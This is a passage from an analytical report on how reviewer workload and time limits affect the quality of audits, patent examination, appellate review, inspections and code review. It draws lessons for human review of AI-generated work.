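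Heo and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing only companies with December year ends. Auditors were doing fieldwork at one of the companies in their data on 2 January 2015, at 425 on 11 February, and at two by 27 March. The researchers counted an audit as busy if at least 70% of its fieldwork fell in the audit firm's own peak, when more than a fifth of the firm's clients had auditors on site.

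| | Busy-season audits | Other audits |
|---|---|---|
| Days of fieldwork | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Accounts with an error that the company later corrected | 14.8% | 10.1% |
| Size of abnormal accruals, as a share of assets (adjusted) | 6.5% | 5.6% |

After adjusting for differences between the companies, Heo and colleagues estimated a 19% increase in the likelihood of a correction, though the coefficient they report implies a larger increase, of nearly 60% in the odds. They detected no effect when they counted only material errors. These occurred at just 91 companies, which may have been too few to show a difference. They also suggest that auditors under pressure tolerate some small errors but not serious ones. If reviewers of AI work do the same, overload is less dangerous than a count of all missed faults would suggest.

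Busy-season audits had only about 4% fewer hours after the year end. On the illustrative detection curve used earlier for shorter reviews, cutting a full review by 4% lets about 7% more failures through. Both estimates for corrections are well above 7%, so the lost hours probably don't explain the whole effect. Fatigue could account for some of the rest, since the researchers estimate that seniors on these audits worked 12.4 hours a day. Differences between companies that the statistical controls missed could also account for some of it.

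### Sixty hours a week

Auditors think they work too many hours in busy season to do the job properly. Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) surveyed 776 current and former auditors for *Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction*. On average, the auditors thought quality started to fall once they worked more than 60 hours a week. They reported working 65 hours in an average busy-season week and 80 at the peak.

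Most respondents blamed deadlines and a shortage of staff. Of those who gave examples of how workload affects quality, 87% described harm, such as shortcuts in audit procedures, less scepticism towards the client, and the loss of experienced colleagues. One senior remembered managers and partners who "would sign off on just about anything" late in the season. These are perceptions, mostly from people in the lower ranks; only 12 of the 776 respondents were partners. Tired auditors may also misjudge when fatigue began to affect their work.

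Internal records from one of the largest global firms point to a similar threshold. Brant Christensen, Nathan Newton and Mike Wilkins found that errors by junior team members rose sharply after 55 hours a week, according to Florida State University's *Managing employee turnover, workload at auditing firms key to maintaining quality* (2021). Most firms demand at least 55 hours a week in the busy season, and people may work more than that because an audit is in trouble. The long hours would then be partly a result of the errors.

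Still, the audit evidence gives some support to Turan's model of a tired reviewer, which assumes that performance holds steady up to a point and then declines. But the threshold for auditors is measured in hours worked per week, while Turan's is measured in items reviewed. A company that wanted to use such a curve for AI review would have to find out whether hours worked or items reviewed tires its reviewers.

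### Offices that grow too fast

Rapid growth is harder for audit firms to plan for than busy seasons, which come every year, and it is closer to what AI companies are going through. In *Growing Pains*, Bills, Swanquist and Whited (2016) used 17,062 annual observations of companies from 2005 to 2010 to study growth in the workload of the companies' local audit offices. Clients of fast-growing offices had larger abnormal accruals and more restatements, whether the growth came from new clients or existing ones.

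The effect vanished after one year. Larger offices also provided better audits in general, so growth seems to do damage only until the office has adjusted. This is encouraging for AI review because it suggests that review capacity is fixed only temporarily. But an audit office has time to adjust after taking on a batch of clients, whereas a company whose AI output multiplies every year could keep falling behind.

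### Distracted offices

Growth and quality could have a common cause, such as an ambitious manager who wins clients and cuts corners. In *Distracted Auditors*, Hadjigavriel, Hansen and Vazquez looked for extra work unrelated to the auditor's quality, and used lawsuits against one client over matters other than accounting. The auditor then has to gather evidence about the likely loss and correspond with lawyers. The office's other clients have no influence over the lawsuit.

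The researchers left out the sued companies and compared the office's remaining clients in its own city with those elsewhere, using American data from 2000 to 2019. In years with a lawsuit, out-of-town clients' accounts were 2.2 percentage points more likely than local clients' to need restating. In other years there was no significant difference. Local clients did no worse than usual, so the offices apparently put less work into the clients they had to travel to. The researchers did not detect the effect at the largest offices, which have more staff to reassign.

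Hadjigavriel and colleagues found that in the year of the lawsuit, out-of-town clients *announced* fewer restatements than local ones. Their explanation is that the distracted auditors were worse at discovering errors. It later emerged that more of that year's accounts were wrong. Someone monitoring the review process by counting the errors found would have thought that things were improving.

*Distracted auditors, audit effort, and earnings quality* (Afzali, Afzali and Ittonen, 2024) reports similar results for audit offices distracted by clients in financial distress, which need closer attention. These offices took 3.3% longer to issue their reports on healthy clients, and those clients inflated their earnings by 0.2 to 0.3% of total assets. This effect also disappeared once the office could give its other clients more attention again.

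Staffing pressure is also associated with worse audits, but the associations are small. *Workload Leverage and the Effect on Audit Quality* measures an office's load by the assets it audits per employee. At firms outside the Big Four, a one-standard-deviation increase in load was associated with 2.5% higher odds of misstated accounts. At the Big Four, a higher load was associated with worse audits only among clients not subject to the accelerated filing deadlines.

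Matthew Ege, Young Hoon Kim and Dechun Wang studied job advertisements that might tempt auditors away during the busy season. George Mason University reports that restatements were 3.6 to 4.3% more likely when such advertisements in a city rose by one standard deviation. The association was stronger in overloaded offices and weaker for auditors who had just received a larger raise than usual.

All these effects are much smaller than those in the example of 1,000 reviews a week, where doubling output raised undetected failures from 2 to 12. This is partly because none of these offices had close to twice the usual work per person. The offices also had ways to cope: staff worked longer hours, firms could lend people to a struggling office, and distracted offices gained fewer new clients. An AI company has the same options, which can absorb a load 10 or 20% too high, but it is hard to see how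 they could absorb one ten times too high.

### Whose extra hour helps most

The evidence doesn't support the prediction that an extra hour of the partner's time is the most valuable, which would follow if that time were the scarcest input. In busy-season audits, the Korean firms cut seniors' hours somewhat and left partners' and juniors' hours about the same. Heo and colleagues then checked whether quality held up better where a given rank did more of the work.

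The busy season's effect on abnormal accruals was smaller when seniors or juniors did a larger share of the work. In audits where seniors did a relatively large share for a client of that size, the busy season added abnormal accruals equal to 0.6% of assets, compared with 0.9% where their share was relatively small. For juniors, the gap was much wider when only accruals that raise profit were counted. The busy season added 0.2% of assets where juniors did a large share and 2.1% where they did a small one. A larger share for partners made no such difference. No rank's share was detectably related to how often companies later corrected errors, so this evidence rests entirely on accruals.

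Aobdia, Choudhary and Newberger (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *The Economics of Audit Production*, with better data on the audits themselves. They used confidential data to relate the make-up of audit teams to the effectiveness of their audits. Audits were more effective when managers and other experienced staff spent more time on them and had more experience, but the lead partner's time and experience were not associated with effectiveness.

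Every audit has a partner, so these studies only compare somewhat more partner time with somewhat less, and the first few hours may still be very valuable. Partners may also spend longer on audits that are going badly, which would hide any benefit from the extra time. Review partners at the largest firms told Heo and colleagues that they put in extra hours when complex issues come up. Still, the studies suggest that the most senior person is not always the bottleneck. An AI company that saved its human hours for final approval would be using them at the stage where the evidence that more time helps is weakest.

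Aobdia and colleagues found that audits were more effective when teams did more of the work before the final phase, and in Korea the busy season did less harm where auditors had done more before the year end. Yet firms didn't move more work earlier for busy-season audits. About two-thirds of the hours already came before the year end, so there may be little left to move. For AI work, the equivalent would be to review a design or an early version instead of waiting for the finished product.

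Regulators also regard workload and the involvement of partners and managers as useful signs of quality. In November 2024, the PCAOB adopted a requirement for audit firms to publish figures on both, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies could publish similar figures for their reviewers at little cost.

### Testing every transaction

The studies so far vary each auditor's workload. Audit software is closer to AI labour, because a firm can run more of it without adding auditor hours. The software can test every transaction instead of a sample, which removes sampling risk. Accountancy Age's *The end of sampling?* (2025) argues that this full-population testing is becoming a practical necessity for British firms.

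Audit software marks each transaction that breaks a rule or looks unusual, such as a payment with no matching order. Auditors call these exceptions. Most have an innocent explanation, but to find out, someone has to look at the documents or ask the client. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, noted in *Addressing Exceptions in the use of Audit Data Analytics* (2021) that many auditors struggle with the large number of outliers their software produces.

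If the software flags 1% of a company's million ledger entries, auditors have 10,000 exceptions to investigate. At ten minutes each, that takes 1,667 hours, more than an entire average Korean audit. For auditors to finish in 150 hours, the software could flag no more than 900 entries, or about one in 1,100.

Auditors can reduce the number of transactions flagged for review by choosing narrower rules. In suspicion scoring, they decide which features of a transaction are risky and write filters for them. *Outlier Detection in Auditing* points out that these filters will probably miss transactions affected by a risk the auditors didn't think of. The paper tests outlier detection as an alternative, using software that looks for entries that differ from the rest and doesn't need a description of errors in advance. This can catch problems nobody thought of, but it may miss false entries that a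 fraudster has made to look routine.

The other solution is to rank the exceptions and follow up the most suspicious. Svanberg (2025), in *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing*, rejects picking them at random, because a random selection contains, on average, the same proportion of true exceptions as the whole list. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 exceptions are real errors and auditors have time to check 900. They would find about 9 errors by choosing at random, but 45 if the top 900 in a ranking had five times the error rate of the whole list.

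But auditors who used the ranking to choose what to review would learn very little about the rest of the list, as with any review aimed at the riskiest items. If they instead reviewed 900 random exceptions and found nine errors, they could estimate that they had missed about 91. Svanberg also recognises that the method best at finding true exceptions may fit auditing standards less well than one that avoids too narrow a focus.

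The burden may also shrink with practice. One auditor told the Journal of Accountancy that analysing all of a client's transactions takes more hours than sampling in the first year, mainly because people have to find and organise the data. He hopes the two will take equal time in the second year, and by the third the full analysis is typically faster. This is one practitioner's account, and the time saved depends on the client's systems staying much the same from year to year. An AI company that changes its models every few months might never see that saving.

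Full-population testing resembles AI labour used for review, so it provides little evidence about AI labour used to produce more work. Running more tests on a ledger doesn't add errors to it. At worst, the extra exceptions waste auditors' time or distract them from better leads. Auditors can also check an entry against a bank statement or supplier's invoice that the client's accounting department didn't write, an advantage that reviewers of AI work often lack.

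### Audit firms that invest in AI

The best evidence on AI in audit firms is fairly positive. In *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022) used more than 310,000 résumés to work out how many AI specialists each of the 36 largest audit firms employed. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's recent AI investment was associated with a 5.0% fall in the likelihood of a restatement and a 0.9% fall in audit fees. The firms also employed 3.6% fewer accountants after three years and 7.1% fewer after four.

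So these firms had more AI labour, fewer people and apparently better audits. This counts against any general claim that assurance must fall when AI labour grows and human labour doesn't. Consistent with this, 17 partners at the eight largest American firms told Fedyk and colleagues that the main purpose of using AI in audits was to improve quality, with efficiency second.

This evidence is weaker than it may look, however. Firms that hire AI specialists may be richer or better run, and might have improved anyway. Restatements could also have fallen because auditors found fewer old errors, as happened in the short run at distracted offices, although there is no particular reason to suspect that here. The study also predates today's AI agents. It covers firms that used AI to help check accounts that still came from their clients, so it isn't evidence of what happens when AI produces the work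 as well. More recent research hasn't settled the matter. In a 2026 review of work on audit teams and new technology, Cameran found the research fragmented, with limited attention to the team as a unit.

The fall in staff could also cause problems later. If it comes mostly from hiring fewer juniors, audit firms will be an early test of Gan's prediction about the supply of experienced evaluators. The records for that test will be unusually good, at least in countries that publish audit hours by rank.

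## Evidence from patent offices, courts and inspectorates

Most of the audit studies compare busy auditors with less busy ones, who may also differ in ways the researchers can't see. Patent offices, courts and inspectorates offer better evidence about cause. In the cases below, a pay rule, a government order, a lottery or the sequence of a day's appointments changed reviewers' workloads for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of the work they were reviewing.

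### Patent examiners after a promotion

An American patent examiner spends an average of 19 hours reading an application, searching for earlier inventions that resemble it and deciding whether to grant a patent. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who can't give a reason to reject it has to grant the patent.

The Patent Office sets the hours for each application by technical field and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts those hours by 10 to 15%, which makes sense if better examiners work faster. A GS-14 examiner gets about half as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner.

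Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to study how having less time affects a review. They collected 1.4 million applications that the office had finished with by 2012, and identified the grade of each of about 9,000 examiners. They compared each examiner with the same person at lower grades, rather than senior examiners with junior ones, because those who stay and win promotion may always have been more inclined to grant patents. They also allowed for changes across the whole office from year to year. Supervisors assign applications within a technical group more or less at random, so promoted examiners don't start receiving better ones.

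| Pay grade | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points | Rise per hour lost since the previous grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 1.1 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| GS-13 with partial signing authority | 25.3 | 16.1 | 1.2 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 1.5 |

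The grant rates cover all fields, but the hours are for one of the most complex. Simpler fields get fewer hours but similar percentage cuts. The 19-point rise is the largest estimate. Other estimates range from 9 to 14 points, including one that separates promotion from years of experience and one that follows only examiners who rose from GS-7 to GS-14.

The fixed input here is the examiner's working week, the variable input is the number of applications that have to fit into it, and the grant rate is a rough measure of assurance. Review became less thorough as examiners rose to GS-14. The share of cited earlier work found by them rather than by the applicant fell by 4 percentage points. The share of their rejections that were for obviousness also fell. These rejections take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. Rejections for uselessness or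 unpatentable subject matter, which need no search, didn't fall, whereas carelessness would probably have reduced all kinds of rejection.

Lighter supervision could explain part of the rise in grant rates, because the last two promotions let examiners sign some or all of their decisions alone. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision. Supervisors may still relax informally, but Frakes and Wasserman argue that this doesn't fit the pattern well. The grant rate jumps at each promotion and eventually drifts down while the examiner stays in the grade, so supervisors would have to relax at once and then slowly tighten again. It seems more likely that examiners learn to manage with less time, though slowly. Examiners who have spent more than eight years at GS-14 have a grant rate about 7 percentage points lower than when they arrived, whereas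 fast-growing audit offices recovered within a year. Frakes and Wasserman suggest phasing in each cut in time over a year.

Spreading review time over everything makes sense only if a half-length review finds more than half of what a full one does, and these results allow a rough test of that. The office granted 68% of applications. Using their largest estimate, Frakes and Wasserman calculate that it would have granted 14 points fewer if every examiner had GS-7 hours. On that estimate, about 46% of applications would be rejected with GS-7 hours and about 27% with half as many. If all the extra rejections were correct, a half-length review found about 60% of the bad applications that a full one found. The smallest estimate implies about 75%. So for patents, reading every application at half depth catches more bad applications than reading half of them fully and granting the rest unread. The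 last column of the table also supports this, because it shows that an hour matters more when fewer are left, although the bottom two rows also include the effect of lighter supervision.

How far this evidence applies to AI outputs depends heavily on what happens by default when a review is unfinished. Patent law requires a grant in that case. An AI company can instead keep every output out of use until a reviewer has written down reasons for approving it, although hurried reviewers may start to write poor ones.

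### How weak the extra patents are

A higher grant rate isn't necessarily bad, because examiners with more time might reject some good applications. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time make the right decision on average, and they look for signs that the extra patents are weak. They reason that if the extra patents lower the average quality of granted patents, those patents must be worse on average than the rest.

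The renewal rate, the share of patents whose owners pay to keep them in force, was 22 percentage points lower after four years for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners, and 42 points lower after eight. Later patents also cited the GS-14 patents somewhat less than those granted by examiners in the middle grades.

The direction of these results supports Frakes and Wasserman, but the eight-year figure is too large for their explanation to account for alone. By their largest estimate, a GS-14 examiner grants about 73% of applications, including 19 percentage points of extra grants, so about a quarter of the patents granted are extra. Even if owners renewed none of these, the renewal rate would fall by at most 26 points. Something else must also have lowered it, unless promotions had a much larger effect on grants in the years the renewal data cover. Renewal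 also measures commercial value rather than validity, since an owner may drop a valid patent on a product that nobody buys.

Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, found a better measure for drug patents. They checked whether the European Patent Office allowed the same patent. Drug companies nearly always apply there too, the legal standards are similar, and the office has a reputation for careful work. The paper concentrates on secondary patents, which cover features such as how a patient takes a drug rather than its active ingredient. After American examiners were promoted, they granted more patents, and the share of their secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points.

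Promotions had no detectable effect of this kind on patents for active ingredients. A chemical structure defines such an invention precisely and makes earlier versions easier to search for, so examiners probably had enough time even after the cut. AI work that people can check quickly against a clear standard should likewise suffer less from a shortage of reviewers.

In 2010 the US Patent Office gave all examiners two more hours per application, and the European office's agreement with their decisions on secondary patents rose. Lighter supervision after promotion can't explain that rise, because examiners of every grade got the extra time. The effect of promotions was also stronger when the American examiner couldn't have seen the European office's search for earlier inventions. That search apparently made up for some of the time examiners lost when promoted, which is encouraging for AI systems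 that assist reviewers. But the European office is a separate institution with its own examiners, whereas an AI assistant may overlook the same things as the AI system whose work it helps to check.

More examination time may not be worth its cost. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that the patent office could reasonably leave weak patents to the courts, because so few patents are ever litigated. For secondary drug patents, Frakes and Wasserman estimate that 50% more examination time would save more in litigation than it cost in staff. One year of such reviews would also bring forward competition from generic drugs by a total of 16.9 years across the affected drugs. They leave open whether the lower profits would discourage enough research to make society worse off overall. An AI company could use Lemley's argument to justify letting most outputs through and closely examining only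 those that turn out to matter. This is reasonable if someone can still undo the damage by then, as a court can by cancelling a patent.

### Appeal courts flooded with immigration cases

Reviewers at an AI company often handle several kinds of work, so a surge in one kind could weaken their scrutiny of another. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) tested for this effect in the US federal appeals courts, which are divided into regional circuits.

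In February 2002 the US Attorney General promised to clear a backlog of some 56,000 immigration cases. The board responsible began to let single members decide most of them, often without explanation, and many more people appealed to the courts against deportation. Most of these appeals went to the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California, where caseloads rose by more than 40%. The courts can't turn appeals away, and Congress had created no new appellate judgeships since 1990.

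Huang studied civil appeals on subjects such as civil rights, injuries and copyright rather than the immigration cases. These appeals come from the district courts, which immigration cases bypass, so the flood of immigration cases could affect them only by adding to the appeal courts' workload. After a delay, the two flooded circuits began to reverse district court rulings less often, while the rate in the other circuits stayed about the same. The number of civil appeals declined slowly and steadily in both groups, which makes a sudden change in the kind of case unlikely.

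The Second Circuit provides another test, this time with fewer judges instead of a larger caseload. Between 1996 and 1998 it lost five of its thirteen active judges while the Senate held up their replacements. Reversals fell, then rebounded sharply once the Senate had filled four of the seats. Politics is a poor explanation for both the fall and the rebound, because the departures and the new appointments each made the court more Democratic.

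In this study, the time of judges and their staff stayed fixed while the number of immigration appeals grew, and the measure of assurance is how often the court overturned a ruling in civil cases. If the judges had spread their time over 40% more cases, each case would have received 71% of the time it got before. On the illustrative detection curve used earlier, that would lower the detection rate from 80% to 68% and raise undetected errors by more than half. The real loss may have been smaller, since an immigration appeal may have taken less time than an average case.

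Fewer reversals don't necessarily mean more mistakes, and Huang had no independent measure of which rulings were wrong. Judges who are short of time have a poor reason to affirm, since a reversal takes longer to research and write. But they may also be right to trust the trial judge. Judge Calvert Magruder once explained that appeal judges are more likely to be right than trial judges mainly because they have more time to think, and hurried judges lose that advantage. By the same logic, a hurried reviewer may be right to defer to a capable AI system, but the company then learns little from the approval.

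The courts' formal rules need not have changed, because judges can cite the same standard of review and apply it less strictly. Huang therefore calls the resulting differences between circuits "silent splits". Litigants didn't seem to notice, as they kept filing appeals at much the same rate. An AI company could have the same problem if its agents flood reviewers with routine code. It should watch how often those reviewers object to safety-critical changes, even when the number of those changes hasn't grown. It could also assign separate reviewers to safety-critical changes, though they would sometimes be idle. The Second Circuit took a step towards this kind of separation in October 2005, when it put most immigration appeals on a separate track without oral argument.

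The losing side in a lawsuit searches the ruling for errors and presents them to the appeal court, so even a busy judge starts with a list. A reviewer of AI work usually has to find the errors unaided, so losing review time is probably more damaging there than in appeals.

### Extra inspections in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what happens when the amount of checking grows and the rest of the system doesn't. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. According to the paper's supplement, this group and the control group each had 480 plants, with an average of about 1.2 inspections per plant in the year before the study.

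The number of inspections is the variable input, and plants' compliance with the pollution limits is the measure of assurance. The process for punishing plants and the regulator's knowledge of which ones were dirty stayed fixed. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which of the two groups a report came from, and Duflo and colleagues found no sign that they treated the groups differently.

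Plants with extra inspections complied only slightly more. In one comparison, about 60% of pollutants were within the legal limit in the control group, and 2.5 percentage points more were within it at plants with extra inspections. Chance could explain that difference. Average pollution hardly changed.

The extra inspections did so little mainly because they went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The extra inspections were assigned at random, so they found fewer of the extreme violators that officials were most likely to act against. Even when a reading was more than five times the limit, officials took no further action about 70% of the time, so a plant's owner had little to fear from an inspection that found a modest violation.

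The experiment changed both the number of inspections and how plants were chosen, so Duflo and colleagues built a model to separate the two effects. In its simulations, inspections of plants the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. If 1,000 chosen inspections remove 300 tonnes of a pollutant, another 1,000 random ones remove only about 100 more, so doubling the inspections raises the total removed by a third.

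The marginal product of inspections fell, but this isn't strictly the law of diminishing returns, which assumes that the added units of input are alike. The extra inspections differed from the earlier ones, so the case is closer to Ricardo's farmer moving onto poorer land. If the regulator had chosen the extra inspections too, it would have sent them to the next-dirtiest plants, and the return would probably have fallen less.

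The experiment suggests that extra AI reviewers add little if nobody knows where to point them or has time to act on what they find. Where monitors already flag far more transcripts than people can read, as at Anthropic, more flags won't help much, but better ranking might. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The random inspections also let the researchers measure how well the regulator's own choices worked.

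The low return on extra factory inspections in Gujarat may not apply to reviews of AI work. Those inspections work mostly by making owners afraid of penalties, so an inspection that leads to no penalty achieves little. A code reviewer who finds a fault can have it fixed immediately. Extra random checks of AI work should therefore be worth more than extra random factory inspections, as long as someone fixes the faults.

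When deterrence does matter, unpredictable timing can replace some inspections. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) estimates that making inspections meant to protect the quality of patient care unpredictable could induce as much extra effort as holding 12% more of them. The equivalent for AI would be checks that an agent can't predict, which take no more of the reviewers' time than predictable ones.

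### An inspector's working day

Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections by local health departments. Inspectors recorded 3.15% fewer violations at each successive inspection of the day. They also recorded 5.07% fewer at inspections that were likely to run past their usual finishing time. Ibanez and Toffel checked whether inspectors leave the cleaner places until later, and found that this didn't explain the decline.

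The fixed input is one inspector's day, the variable input is the number of visits that day, and the measure of assurance is the number of violations recorded per visit. Inspections become less thorough as the day goes on, and the marginal product of a visit falls slowly. If the decline compounds, the inspector records about 12% fewer violations on the fifth visit than on the first. The fifth visit still adds to the day's total, so there is no sign of the negative returns in Turan's model of a tired reviewer.

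The inspectors' days were fairly light, however. The data behind Ibanez and Toffel's online supplement include 5,328 first visits of the day but only 3,618 second ones. The estimates therefore provide little evidence about someone who has to approve fifty code changes in a day. Restaurant inspectors also get a break from inspecting as they walk or drive between visits, and they work through a list of known violations. Reviewers of unfamiliar AI work have no such list and may tire faster.

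Inspectors were stricter after visiting a restaurant with more violations. Each additional violation there raised the number they recorded at the next, unrelated establishment by 1.51%. They also recorded more at the next establishment if conditions at the first had worsened since its last inspection, but they did not record correspondingly fewer if conditions had improved. This fits the low-prevalence effect and gives some support to planting known failures among the outputs that reviewers check, although the study doesn't show whether the stricter inspectors caught more real violations or recorded more doubtful ones.

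Better scheduling could recover some of the loss without new inspectors. The published version of the study, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if managers removed the effects of the daily schedule and doubled the influence of bad results at one inspection on the next. Similarly, a company could have people review the riskiest AI outputs in the morning and avoid starting long reviews at the end of the workday.

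## Evidence from code review, bug reports and peer review

Unlike auditors, patent examiners and judges, who mostly check work by people, software teams and scientific conferences now have to check a great deal of work by AI systems. That work has grown much faster than the number of people who can review it. Studies show what organisations give up first when their reviewers run short of time, but few measure how many serious failures get through as a result.

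### From lines of code to releases

Programmers save their work in small batches called commits. They submit related commits as a pull request, a proposed change to the main code that colleagues can inspect before anyone merges it. Teams periodically package the code as a release, a version for others to use.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how AI tools affected each of these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for hosting software projects. In a matched event study, they paired each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one active on the same date a year earlier, and compared how the output of the two changed afterwards. The one-year gap reduces the risk that the comparison developers were privately using the same tools.

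| Increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer | Agents that work on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – |

The effects of the three tools add up to a rise of about 180% in commits and 30% in releases. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, agents that work on their own can't publish a release. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 145%, still almost five times the rise in releases.

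Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make any tool appear to increase output. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI. Commits by developers who adopted Docker settled at 23% above their earlier level, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the effect of AI agents.

### An elasticity of 0.25

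The explanation that Demirer and colleagues offer is a chain of stages. At each stage, people take what the previous stage produced and add their own effort, such as reviewing, coordinating and designing. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, this stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA^r + (1 − θ)]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the previous stage delivers 1% more, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between those deliveries and human effort. Values of 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ best fit the results for autocomplete. The left-hand side of the first table of elasticities also uses an elasticity of 0.25, and output there soon reached a ceiling.

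The upper limit is just as low here. The table compares the measured effects of autocomplete with the formula's results for a 228% rise in lines of code and for an unlimited rise.

| Stage | Measured increase | Formula, 228% more code | Formula, unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 14% |
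| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

If the formula is right, autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the extra releases that any tool for writing lines of code could deliver.

Demirer and colleagues call the result suggestive. They fitted two parameters to five measurements, assumed that both parameters were the same at every stage, and used data only on autocomplete, as developers used it in 2022. The formula predicts poorly for agents. It predicts that unlimited code would raise the number of files changed by 59%, but developers who adopted agents that work alongside them changed 187% more files. Agents evidently do some of the later work that people used to do, which raises the ceiling. Human effort in this model also includes much more than review, and some teams may release a new version every month however much code they have written.

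Most importantly, the elasticity measures output, not safety. The model assumes that AI work is useless until someone has reviewed it, so it leaves out unreviewed work that goes into use and fails. A low elasticity might even be a good sign, because if developers release only what they have checked, releases will fall far behind the amount of code written but the software will be as safe as before. If developers approve everything without checking it, releases will keep up with code and the elasticity will look high, but there will be many more undetected failures.

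Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from how much people used new apps. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not. More of the new apps had hardly any users, either because they were worse or because people hadn't found them yet.

### Slower approval, steady bug reports

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked more closely at the review stage, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software that tracks the work of engineering teams. Firms adopted AI agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all.

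The results have changed as the data have grown. A preliminary version covered 500 companies. The next table gives the August 2026 and 14 November versions. The November figures are as reported by Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Effect of adopting AI agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
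| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Review | Slower, with more comments and more revisions | Time to approval +56.1%, comments per change +38.6% |

In the paper's November version, the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. With 36% more pull requests, this means roughly a quarter fewer reported bugs per pull request. After reading the paper, Woodruff withdrew a claim he had made only days earlier, that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it unread. The paper is the best evidence so far that speed can fall without a loss of quality.

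But these firms moved people into review, so human review capacity did not stay fixed. Coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%, slightly more than the rise in pull requests. Each pull request therefore got about 6% more human review time. That is encouraging for any company that can do the same, but we can learn little from it about what would have happened if review hours had stayed fixed.

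Approval took longer partly because changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer. Active review, once it began, also took 58.5% longer. Much of that time was probably spent waiting for the programmer to revise the change or for the reviewer to come back to it. If it had all been working time, review labour would have more than doubled, because there were also 36% more pull requests.

Firms may find it hard to keep adding reviewers. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. New employees have to learn a system before reviewing changes to it, and so do experienced engineers who move from another team.

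The evidence on quality is also thinner than the evidence on speed. Bug reports count only the failures that someone noticed and recorded. When lawsuits distracted auditors, their other clients at first announced fewer accounting errors, because nobody had found the errors yet. Engineers who spend more of their week reviewing might likewise log fewer bugs. Woodruff points out that the paper has no data on outages, and that firms that pay to measure their engineers' work are probably more disciplined than most. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed did describe outages caused by AI-written commits, and that engineer's company now requires a senior engineer to approve any AI-written code.

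Woodruff thinks the gap between 36% more pull requests and 14% more completed tasks exists because reviewers catch poor work and send it back. That may explain some of the gap, but some of it could also be code still waiting in the queue, or changes too minor to have been made into tasks.

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review continues at its present speed, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Woodruff worries about how managers will respond to these results. They could speed up review by giving reviewers smaller changes and better tests, or by letting more code through automatically. Time to approval would fall in both cases, so a company would need to measure the detection rate separately, for example with planted failures, to tell them apart.

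### Shallower reviews

Reviewers' own accounts are less reassuring. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026 and interviewed 24 more. The researchers don't name the company, but most of them work at Microsoft.

About 35% of the developers said that at least half the time, they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Among those who had worked as developers before AI tools arrived, 47% said this now happened more often and 19% said less often. 56% said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, while 22% said it had become easier. 56% also said they felt more drained by reviewing, while 24% disagreed.

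This may be consistent with Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews got longer, because respondents also reported larger changes. 60% of them saw overlarge pull requests more often than before, and 13% saw them less often. A reviewer who spends 50% longer on a change that is twice as big is still less thorough. Only about 9% of the developers who received the survey responded, and people who were fed up with reviewing may have been keener to take part. The survey also measured how thorough reviewers felt, not how many faults they missed.

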